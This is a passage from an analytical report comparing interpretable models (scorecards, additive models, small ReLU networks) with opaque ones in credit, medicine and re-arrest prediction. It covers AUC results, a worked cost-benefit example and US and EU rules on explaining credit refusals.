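2. Turn each cut-off into a yes-or-no column, such as "external risk estimate below 64". Where risk should only fall as the feature rises, require all these columns to have non-negative weights.
3. Group related features into ten subscales, such as delinquency or length of credit history, and fit a small logistic regression to each. Its output is a probability of default based on that group alone.
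4. Fit a final logistic regression to the ten probabilities, again with non-negative weights.

The external risk estimate, a summary of other risk markers, has cut-offs at 64, 71, 76 and 81. A borrower with an estimate of 33 is below all four and gets 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 points, minus 1.094 for having a recorded value, for a total of 1.799. A borrower with an estimate of 73 is below only the last two and gets 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 0.269. Since no weight for a cut-off can be negative, a higher estimate can never raise the predicted risk. Borrowers with missing values get separate weights that depend on why the value is missing.

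The finished model is not strictly additive in its 23 features. Step 3 converts each group's points into a probability before step 4 adds up the probabilities, and that conversion flattens out near 0 and 1. Another sign of delinquency therefore changes the prediction less for someone whose delinquency sub-score is already very high. Chen and colleagues also fitted a single-layer version without subscales, which is a true additive model. The table compares both versions with other models, averaged over ten test sets.

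| Model | AUC with binned features | AUC with original features |
|---|---|---|
| Ten sub-scores | 0.806 | – |
| Single-layer additive model | 0.805 | – |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.771 |
| XGBoost | 0.800 | 0.782 |
| Neural network with two layers | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Random forest | 0.757 | 0.744 |

Rudin reports in *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?* that the sub-score model was right for 73.8% of borrowers and the best opaque model for 73%. This lead and the sub-score model's lead in AUC over XGBoost are too small to matter. The standard deviation of its AUC across the ten test sets was 0.025, four times its AUC lead. The results suggest that the sub-score model and the opaque models performed about equally well, which is enough to support the argument that the lender did not need an opaque model. Sudjianto and colleagues fitted merged networks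 to the same data and reached the same AUC. Most of these networks were close to a single logistic regression.

More surprisingly, the second column shows that binning raised the AUC of logistic regression by 0.030, nearly as much as the 0.035 difference between logistic regression and CatBoost in the benchmark of 14 datasets. If binning helped as much elsewhere, a scorecard would match boosted trees on many portfolios. But binning also improved XGBoost by 0.018, although boosted trees learn their own cut-offs during training and shouldn't benefit from it. This suggests the opaque models trained on the original features were overfitting or poorly tuned, and stronger ones might have outperformed the scorecard.

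The borrowers had also been screened in advance as risky, and about half defaulted. Screening removes the easy cases, so the remaining outcomes depend more on luck, which narrows the differences between models.

Lenders still need to be careful when they use the readable model to give reasons. For one applicant with a predicted risk of 95.2%, the four listed factors included both "average months in file is 48 or less" and "69 or less", even though the first implies the second. The method also ranks subscales by their total points instead of their distance from an average applicant's points, so it can list a heavily weighted subscale as a reason even when the applicant is average on it.

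First prize went to an IBM model that asks only six questions. It was right for 71.8% of borrowers, a cost of two percentage points for a model short enough to memorise. Rudin gives its AUC as 0.62, which looks far worse, but the figure is puzzling. For a model that only answers yes or no,

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac12\,(\text{share of defaulters caught} + \text{share of good borrowers cleared})$$

If half the borrowers default, the right-hand side equals the accuracy, so the AUC should be about 0.72. The lower figure may be due to how the scores were computed. Either way, a rule with only two possible answers can't rank borrowers who get the same answer, and a lender needs that ranking if it charges riskier borrowers more.

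### Logistic regression against machine learning in medicine

Clinical researchers have compared logistic regression with machine learning so often that others can review the results. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, examined 71 studies from 2016 and 2017, which contained 282 usable comparisons. To judge the risk of bias, they asked five questions about each comparison:

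- Was the test of accuracy clear and sound?
- Did both models go through the same selection of variables?
- Did both treat continuous measurements, such as age, in the same way?
- Did both have the same predictors available?
- Did any correction for rare outcomes apply to both?

A comparison counted as low-risk only if it met all five criteria, and 145 did. The average difference between machine learning and logistic regression was zero in these comparisons. In the other 137, machine learning was ahead by an average of 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.47) on the scale of $\log\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}}$. If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.80, this difference would give machine learning an AUC of 0.85.

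Poor testing plausibly explains much of that advantage. In 48 of the 71 studies, the testing of at least one model was unclear or possibly biased, for example because the researchers tuned the model on all the data, including the test cases. A flexible model gains more from this mistake than logistic regression because it has more ways to fit those cases. But the two sets of comparisons also came from different hospitals and diseases, so bias may not account for the whole difference.

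The review's evidence is weaker than its title suggests. For the comparisons at low risk of bias, the confidence interval for the difference in logit AUC runs from −0.18 to 0.18. If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.80, machine learning could therefore have averaged between 0.77 and 0.83. An advantage of 0.03 would matter to many hospitals and is about the size of CatBoost's lead in credit.

The machine learning models in the review were also weaker than today's. Single decision trees, the most common type, did worse than the others, and nearly all the neural networks had one hidden layer. The typical study had 1,250 patients, and only eight patients with the rarer outcome for each predictor. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, cite a study in which random forests needed more than 20 times as many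 patients with the rarer outcome per predictor as logistic regression did. They argue that logistic regression often has the advantage on clinical tables because they are small and noisy and have few predictors, and that hospitals would gain more from better records than from more complex models.

Christodoulou and colleagues did not count additive models as machine learning, so their review can't show whether curved effects predict better than straight-line ones. Researchers checked for curved effects in their logistic regressions in only seven of the 71 studies. In 56 studies they did not discuss calibration, or how well predicted risks match observed rates. A doctor who treats everyone above a 10% risk needs those predictions to be accurate.

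### Newer clinical reviews

More recent reviews of single diseases disagree, mostly because they compare different things. *Comparing machine learning models and traditional approaches* pooled 12 studies of obstructive coronary artery disease, with 89,143 patients, and found that machine learning had an AUC 0.09 higher than traditional approaches (0.05 to 0.13). An estimated 95% of the variation between the studies' results reflected real differences between the studies, so the average may not describe any of them well.

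*Gastric cancer survival prediction using artificial intelligence models* reports that machine learning outperformed the methods it was compared with by 0.04 (0.02 to 0.07). But in three of the five studies, that method was tumour staging, which sorts patients into a few categories by how far the cancer has spread. A model that also uses age and blood tests should predict survival better than staging alone, and a logistic regression or an EBM with the same information might too.

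Two reviews of stroke prediction differ on whether machine learning or regression has the higher AUC. *Clinical prediction rules for cognitive outcomes post-stroke* reports a pooled AUC of 0.88 for machine learning and 0.79 for regression. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reports 0.81 for machine learning and 0.83 for regression. Recanalization is futile when a patient does badly even though surgeons reopen the blocked artery. Both reviews pool models that different teams fitted to different patients, so neither isolates the effect of the method. In the second review, AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.98 for machine learning but only from 0.78 to 0.87 for regression, so a hospital that picked a published model at random would take a larger risk with machine learning.

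### Additive models in intensive care

In the 2021 version of the neural additive model paper, Agarwal and colleagues tested additive models more directly on patient data. They predicted deaths in intensive care from the MIMIC-II hospital records, using five rounds of training and testing.

| Model | AUC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.768 | 0.008 |
| Logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.007 |
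| NAM | 0.830 | 0.008 |
| Deep network | 0.832 | 0.009 |
| EBM | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.006 |

The EBM closes 0.044 of the 0.053 gap between logistic regression and XGBoost, so in this case a readable model loses little accuracy if it can fit curves rather than only straight lines. Results on the pneumonia data were similar, with an early EBM slightly outperforming boosted trees.

These numbers are probably ordinary AUCs, meaning areas under the ROC curve. The table labels them only "AUC", but the paper's text describes them as areas under the precision-recall curve, which depend on how common deaths are. The same table gives logistic regression 0.975 on card-fraud data, which would be very surprising for a precision-recall area because fraud is so rare.

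On the card-fraud data, the NAM scored 0.980 and XGBoost 0.981. In the regression task of predicting FICO scores, the NAM's error was 4% higher than XGBoost's. All these results predate current foundation models, so XGBoost no longer represents the best accuracy an opaque model can reach.

### Predicting re-arrest

Most comparisons in criminal justice use the same records, which ProPublica collected on defendants in Broward County, Florida. They include each person's COMPAS score and whether police arrested the person again within two years. Dressel and Farid, in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), found that COMPAS was right for about 65% of the defendants and had an AUC of 0.70. A linear model with only two features, age and number of previous convictions, was right for about 67%. A support vector machine with seven features, an opaque classifier that can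 fit curved boundaries, did no better than COMPAS.

Rudin's paper against explaining opaque models gives a list of three rules that predicts re-arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no re-arrest for everyone else. The list's rates of false alarms and missed cases were similar to those of COMPAS.

Additive models rank defendants somewhat better than COMPAS. Agarwal and colleagues' NAM had an AUC of 0.737 (standard deviation 0.010), and the spline model and EBM variant that Chang and colleagues fitted had AUCs of 0.743 and 0.745. The comparison favours the additive models because they were trained on Broward County's own records, while COMPAS is a fixed commercial product. It would be fairer to compare them with an opaque model trained on the same records. Agarwal and colleagues write that their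 NAM is as accurate as such models, but the table they cite omits the defendant data.

Another version of the model predicts re-arrest for men and women as two related tasks. For each feature, it learns several curves and mixes them differently for each sex. The AUC rose by only 0.002 overall and by 0.007 for women, well within the variation between runs. But the seriousness of the charge mattered almost twice as much for women as for men, and the effect of race differed between the sexes. A single curve for everyone had hidden these differences because 81% of the defendants were men.

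Short models also leave less room for data-entry errors, an advantage that benchmarks don't measure. COMPAS can require 137 entries. Rudin calculates that if each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, 75% of the forms contain at least one error. With two entries, the figure is 2%. Rudin gives the example of Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score.

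### Re-arrest is not reoffending

All these AUCs measure how well a model predicts arrests, but a judge wants to know whether a defendant will reoffend. Suppose 40% of people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend. Police catch half of the reoffenders in the first neighbourhood and three quarters in the second, where they patrol more. The recorded re-arrest rates are therefore 20% and 30%. A model will get a better AUC if it rates people from the second neighbourhood as riskier, even though they are no more likely to reoffend.

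Using arrests as the label also limits what an AUC can show. In the first neighbourhood, a model that identified reoffenders perfectly would have an AUC of only 0.875 when tested against arrests. This is because a quarter of the people without an arrest did reoffend, and the model would give them the same high score as the reoffenders who were arrested.

A more accurate opaque model doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, since it can learn patterns of policing in more detail. An additive model at least shows a curve for each feature, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest setting the race curve to zero after training. They expect this to lower the AUC, but a lower AUC wouldn't show that the edit was wrong, for the same reason that AUC on past patients couldn't show whether the repair to the asthma effect was right. However, zeroing the race curve doesn't remove what the model has learned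 about policing through correlated features, such as the number of earlier arrests.

### The differences side by side

The table gives each model's AUC and the difference between them, calculated as the readable model minus the opaque one, so a negative difference means the readable model is less accurate. No row compares an additive model with a foundation model, the comparison that would be most useful to a lender or hospital choosing a model today. The standard deviations show how much each model's AUC varied between test sets. They overstate the uncertainty about the difference between two models, because a hard test set lowers both models' scores.

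| Domain and dataset | Readable model | Opaque model | Difference | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: 14 default datasets | Logistic regression, 0.715 | TabPFN-3, 0.764 | −0.050 | Behind on all 14; 87% probability that the gap exceeds 0.01 |
| Credit: the same 14 datasets | Logistic regression, 0.715 | CatBoost, 0.750 | −0.035 | A rank test on four selected models did not separate the two |
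| Credit: FICO contest | Ten sub-scores, 0.806 | XGBoost on binned features, 0.800 | +0.006 | Standard deviations 0.025 and 0.029 |
| Medicine: 145 low-risk comparisons | Logistic regression | Various, mostly older methods | 0.00 | About −0.03 to +0.03 for an AUC near 0.80 |
| Medicine: deaths in intensive care | EBM, 0.835 | XGBoost, 0.844 | −0.009 | Standard deviations 0.007 and 0.006; one hospital dataset |
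| Criminal justice: Broward County | NAM, 0.737 | COMPAS, 0.70 | +0.04 | Separate studies; only the NAM learned from local records |

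## Choosing a model for a given decision

Published gaps in AUC between interpretable and opaque models range from zero to several hundredths. A lender can't know in advance how large the gap will be for its own applicants, so it has to measure the gap on its own records and then work out how much it matters.

### The procedure

1. Choose a measure that reflects the decision, such as the number of defaults among a fixed number of approved loans. Set aside the most recent borrowers for a final check.
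2. Fit four models to the remaining records: logistic regression, an additive model, a small ReLU network and the strongest opaque model available. Use the same features and the same training and test splits for all of them, and tune them with similar effort.
3. Measure the gap between the best readable model and the opaque one, with its uncertainty.
4. Find out which applicants or which combinations of features produce the gap.
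5. Try to close it, and measure what remains.
6. Weigh the remaining gap against the value of a readable model and make a provisional choice. Then compare the two models once on the borrowers set aside at the start.

Comparing the four models also helps explain the data. If the additive model clearly beats logistic regression, some effects are curved or depend on a second feature. If the network beats the additive model, the pair functions are probably missing some interactions. The network should be small enough to read, with perhaps 5 to 20 hidden units, and the modeller should record how many activation regions contain borrowers. In late 2026 the opaque candidates should include both a tuned boosted ensemble and a tabular foundation model. Rudin accepts opaque models as a way to find out what accuracy is possible.

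The model should be trained on older loans and tested on newer ones, because the lender will use it on future applicants. If one person has several loans, they should all go in the same split.

### What a gap costs

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that each model would approve 80,000 loans a year, and that 4.0% of the loans approved by the readable model would default, compared with 3.8% for the opaque one. Each default costs the lender $5,000. The readable model then costs an extra

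$$80{,}000 \times (0.040 - 0.038) \times \$5{,}000 = 160 \times \$5{,}000 = \$800{,}000$$

a year. A difference of 0.2 percentage points sounds negligible, but it could pay for several analysts.

The uncertainty in this figure comes from the applicants whom the two models treat differently. Suppose both models approve the same 74,000 people, and each approves 6,000 others whom the other model refuses. If 560 of the readable model's 6,000 default and 400 of the opaque model's do, the difference of 160 has a standard error of about

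$$\sqrt{560\,(1-0.093) + 400\,(1-0.067)} \approx 30$$

A 95% interval therefore runs from about 100 to 220 defaults, or from $0.5 million to $1.1 million a year. With a tenth as many test cases and the same default rates, the interval would run from a saving of $0.1 million to a cost of $1.7 million, and the lender couldn't tell whether the gap was real. Neither interval includes the variation from training, so the lender should also refit both models on several splits and see how much the difference changes.

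With real records, the lender can compare the models only on past borrowers, for example by having each model pick the safest 80% of them. The difference in performance between the models may be larger or smaller among all applicants.

### Finding and closing the gap

The lender can first compare the two models' errors within groups, such as renters and homeowners or new and existing customers. To look for missing interactions, it can refit the boosted ensemble with trees limited to two features each. If this restricted ensemble is as accurate as the full one, the additive model is probably missing a pairwise interaction or fitting one too coarsely. If it is clearly less accurate, the full ensemble relies on interactions among three or more features, and a ReLU network or a constructed feature may help more than adding pairs.

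Some gaps in accuracy between flexible and readable models come from faults in the data. If staff fill in a column only after a default, a flexible model may make more use of it than a readable one, but that advantage will disappear when the lender scores new applicants.

To continue the invented example, suppose self-employed borrowers account for 110 of the 160 extra defaults, because an unsteady income matters more for them than for employees. The lender adds a pair function of employment type and income variation, which eliminates those 110 defaults. The remaining gap is 50 defaults, or $250,000 a year. Because the lender used its test results to improve the readable model, those results are now biased in that model's favour, so it needs to compare the models again on the borrowers it set aside at the start.

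Rudin's experience of closing gaps comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets and cable accounting records from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results exposed errors in the records and false assumptions about how the records had been produced, and correcting these improved the predictions. In the end, the most accurate models were sparse and used meaningful features. This supports the advice to try to close a gap before accepting it, but it is a single project, and Rudin calls the improvement "significant" without giving a figure.

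### What readability can save

The lender also needs to estimate the value of being able to read the model. For errors found before use, this is roughly the chance that a new model contains a serious fault, times the increase in the chance of finding it that comes from reading the model, times the loss the fault would cause. The amounts in the table are again invented.

| Saving | Annual value | What researchers have measured |
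|---|---|---|
| Errors found before use | 10% × 40 percentage points × $5 million = $200,000 | Individual cases, such as the asthma effect in the pneumonia model, but not how often readability leads to such a discovery |
| Cheaper validation | $150,000 | Apparently nothing; the claim rests on argument |
| Refusals that applicants can understand and contest | $50,000 | How often explanation methods disagree, but not what clearer reasons save |

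These savings add up to $400,000. That is less than the original gap of $800,000 but more than the $250,000 that remained after the repair, so the repair changes the decision. The least certain number is the chance of a serious fault, but the result is not very sensitive to it. With a gap of $250,000, the readable model would still break even if that chance were only 2.5%.

Researchers have measured accuracy gaps much more thoroughly than any of these savings, so the savings are easy to leave out of a comparison. A lender can collect some of the missing figures itself, such as how many hours its validators spend on each model and how many refusals it reverses after a complaint. In experiments with users, seeing a model's coefficients did not improve people's estimates, so those experiments don't support counting better daily decisions as another saving.

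Comparing models by the lender's profits and losses also leaves out harm to other people. A default, for example, can ruin a borrower's credit for years. A hospital would do better to count the missed and unnecessary treatments under each model than to convert them into dollars.

### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

As of late 2026, the main US and EU rules described here require reasons, information about the decision, or evidence that a model is sound, but none requires a readable model.

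In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to explain credit refusals. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must be specific, and telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. There is no fixed number of reasons, but according to the commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help.

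The commentary also describes two ways to select the reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among all applicants, or with the average among applicants who barely passed. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

An additive model makes it easy to compare an applicant with all applicants and with those who only just pass. For the applicant whose card utilisation adds 0.9 to the log-odds of default and whose past delinquencies add 0.6, utilisation is the larger reason if each term averages about zero among all applicants. But if applicants who only just pass average 0.7 for utilisation and 0.1 for delinquencies, this applicant is 0.2 worse than they are on utilisation and 0.5 worse on delinquencies, so delinquencies are the larger reason. Because the main reason depends on the comparison, the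 lender should list both reasons.

A ReLU network has no single score for each factor, because the coefficient on a factor such as debt ratio can differ between activation regions. A lender could compare the applicant only with people in the same region, but few of them may have been narrowly approved. If it uses people from other regions, part of the difference in scores comes from the coefficients rather than the applicant's record. The lender should choose one comparison and document it.

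With an opaque model, the lender has to estimate the contributions with a method such as SHAP. The commentary doesn't forbid this, but the reasons must "accurately describe" the factors the lender actually scored. FinRegLab, a research organisation that studies technology in finance, therefore includes in its *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) a check that the explanation technique is reliable in the context where the lender uses it.

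Several recent changes leave this duty in place. According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, on May 12, 2025 the bureau withdrew two circulars on refusal notices, one of them about complex algorithms. The rule that the circulars explained remains in force. In April 2026 the bureau amended Regulation B, effective July 21. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) describes three principal changes, none of which concerns refusal notices: they cover disparate impact (a neutral practice that harms a protected group), statements that discourage people from applying, and special-purpose credit programmes.

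States can add their own duties. From January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct inaccuracies (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). A bank can do this with an opaque model, but a short model with few inputs makes it easier for customers to find the mistake that affected the decision.

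### US guidance on bank models

On April 17, 2026, US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, treats complexity as one factor that raises a model's inherent risk, but it doesn't rule out complex models. Where a theoretical review is impractical, the guidance suggests that validators may use "interpretability measures" or compare the model with others.

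The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, but a tabular foundation model that outputs a probability of default presumably remains within its scope. So does a short scorecard, because the exemption for simple arithmetic and fixed rules does not cover methods based on statistical theory.

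One of the agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC's bulletin on the new guidance, also rescinds its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and announces that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for banks' use of AI, which it calls "super intelligence", including in credit decisions. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that explainability is one of several possible factors in classifying risk, and that the framework creates no new requirements and leaves banks' existing legal duties unchanged.

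The advocacy group Better Markets objects that the framework does not address models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). Regulation B already requires lenders to give reasons for such refusals, so the criticism is better understood as a complaint about supervision. If examiners don't check whether the stated reasons are accurate, a bank has less incentive to check them itself.

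### European duties

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on February 27, 2025, in a case where an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts that the court required companies to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough to show customers which personal data the assessment used and how. Giving customers the algorithm or a list of every step in the calculation does not meet this requirement.

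This requires more than the US notice, because "length of residence" alone doesn't show how the lender used that fact. An additive model's curve shows this directly. For a ReLU network, the lender could state the applicant's local formula in plain words and describe the group it applies to. A bare list of coefficients would probably fail for the same reason as the algorithm itself. The ruling doesn't forbid opaque models, but an approximate explanation may not describe the procedure the company "actually applied".

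The EU AI Act classifies AI for credit assessment as high-risk. The duties for such systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* identifies the amendment as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since July 27, 2026. The new date also applies to AI in law enforcement. The duties for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices start in 2028.

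Article 13 of the EU AI Act's 2024 text requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in certain decisions about them. Neither article requires a particular type of model. A lender may still be using the model it chooses now in December 2027, so the lender should check in advance that it can produce these explanations.

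### A ReLU network or an additive model?

A small ReLU network suits data in which features have different effects in different groups. Suppose each of 20 features affects new and existing customers differently. An additive model would need 20 curves and 20 pair functions to represent this, while two linear formulas, one for each group, need only 42 numbers. If the lender already knows which groups matter, it can fit a separate additive model to each. The network is more useful when nobody knows the groups in advance, or when they depend on a combination of features, as in the home-loan data, where credit score and loan-to-value ratio together separated the borrowers.

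A network can also represent joint effects of three or more features, which ordinary pair functions cannot. But the lender should choose the network only if it beats the additive model on the same splits and still has few enough regions to read.

An additive model is the better choice when a regulator or risk committee wants a single explanation that applies to everyone. It also makes monotonicity easier to guarantee. To show that predicted risk never falls as late payments increase, a validator checks the late-payment curve together with any pair functions that include late payments.

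In a ReLU network the rule has to hold in every region, including regions with no past borrowers. For a network with one hidden layer, the coefficient of feature $j$ is

$$\tilde w_j = \sum_{k\,\text{on}} v_k w_{kj}$$

where $w_{kj}$ is the weight from the feature to hidden unit $k$ and $v_k$ is that unit's output weight. If every product $v_k w_{kj}$ is zero or positive, no combination of units can give a negative coefficient, so the rule holds everywhere. Suppose instead that two units have products of 0.6 and −0.4. The coefficient is 0.2 when both are on but −0.4 when only the second is, and the second case may occur only for unusual applicants. A developer can impose the sign condition during training, at some cost in flexibility. Otherwise, someone has to prove that no reachable region has a negative coefficient, for example with a mixed-integer solver.

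### How bank validators check each kind of model

Bank validators review a model independently of the people who built it. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, divide this review into conceptual soundness, outcome analysis and ongoing monitoring. They wrote under the 2011 guidance, but the 2026 version keeps all three parts. Under conceptual soundness, they favour features with a clear business meaning, such as the debt-to-income ratio, and effects that run in one direction. They also recommend care with interactions, because a complicated combination of features can be hard to interpret even in a simple model.

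These principles lead to different checks for each kind of model:

| Part of validation | Additive model | Small ReLU network | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Compare curves and pair plots with what credit staff expect; look for terms that cancel out | Count the occupied regions; compare coefficients across them; find regions with few borrowers or only one outcome | Compare with a readable model; test the explanation method |
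| Outcome analysis | Measure errors by group and along each curve | Measure errors by region, and for borrowers near a boundary | Measure errors by group, and where the opaque and readable models disagree |
| Ongoing monitoring | Track how many applicants fall where a curve has little data | Track how many applicants have new activation patterns | Track changes in the inputs and in disagreement with the readable model |

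The additive model has an advantage in the first row because people who don't build models can help review it. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve values questions from business managers, particularly about unexpected results. A credit manager can question a dip in the late-payments curve without knowing how the software fitted it. For a similar question about a ReLU network, someone has to work out which regions contain the dip.

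The additive model's advantage grows when the bank retrains its model. A validator can draw the new curves over the old ones and concentrate on the differences. A retrained ReLU network may have different regions, so its new formulas may not correspond to the old ones. The validator can still compare predictions, but may have to review all the formulas again.

A readable model is still useful as a benchmark for validators even if the bank deploys the opaque one. Applicants to whom the two models assign very different risks are good cases to examine first.

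### The case for an opaque model with safeguards

Suppose, again with an invented number, that a hospital has followed the whole procedure and that, of every 1,000 patients with a dangerous infection, its opaque model still identifies 30 more than its readable model, with the same false alarm rate. The gap is well outside the margin of error, it persists at other hospitals, and the team has failed to close it with new features, pairs or a small network. Rejecting the opaque model would harm patients whose infections it would have caught, while the benefit of readability would depend on staff noticing faults that they often miss in experiments.

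The hospital could reduce the risks of the opaque model in several ways. It could run the readable model alongside it and send cases where the two strongly disagree to a senior doctor. It could first test its explanation method on an additive model, where the true contributions are known, and reject the method if it fails to recover them. For some boosted ensembles, it could compute exact answers to individual questions about the model. It could also decide in advance how far performance may fall before staff return to the readable model.

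A lender whose network is much more accurate than its additive model could make a similar argument for using the network, since US law requires lenders to give accurate reasons but not a readable formula. The argument is weaker for predicting re-arrest, because very short models have matched the accuracy of a commercial risk score, and extra accuracy may partly reflect where police make arrests.

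Rudin replies that such cases are hard to find. In her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, she had not found a high-stakes problem that required an opaque model. That experience deserves some weight, but it predates the foundation models that now lead benchmarks, and it can't replace a measurement on the hospital's own patients.

Her stronger objection is to the safeguards themselves, because an explanation method is a second model, which gives the hospital two models to troubleshoot instead of one. If an explanation looks wrong, staff may not know whether the fault lies in the explanation or the prediction. Testing the method on an additive model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a method can work on sums of curves and still fail on complicated interactions.

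Rudin also points out that people often know relevant facts that are not in the model. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current offence, so judges have to combine it with the score themselves, and they may not know that it is missing. They could learn this from a published list of inputs, even if the model were opaque, but they still wouldn't know how far to adjust the risk. With a readable model, they could at least see how much related facts had already contributed to the score.

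Finally, she warns that companies that charge for each prediction could lose their profits if customers switched to a simple formula. If a vendor claims that only its opaque product is accurate enough, that claim therefore needs an independent test. The 2026 bank guidance applies the same principles to purchased models, though it acknowledges that the vendor may withhold the code and data. A bank can still score its own past borrowers with the product and compare the results with those of an additive model fitted to the same people.

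In the invented loan example, readability is worth $400,000 to the lender. Once the lender has reduced the gap between the models to $250,000, the readable model is the better choice, as Rudin argues. If the gap had stayed at $800,000 despite every attempt to close it, the lender would have had a reasonable case for the opaque model, provided that its safeguards cost less than the $400,000 by which the gap exceeded the value of readability.
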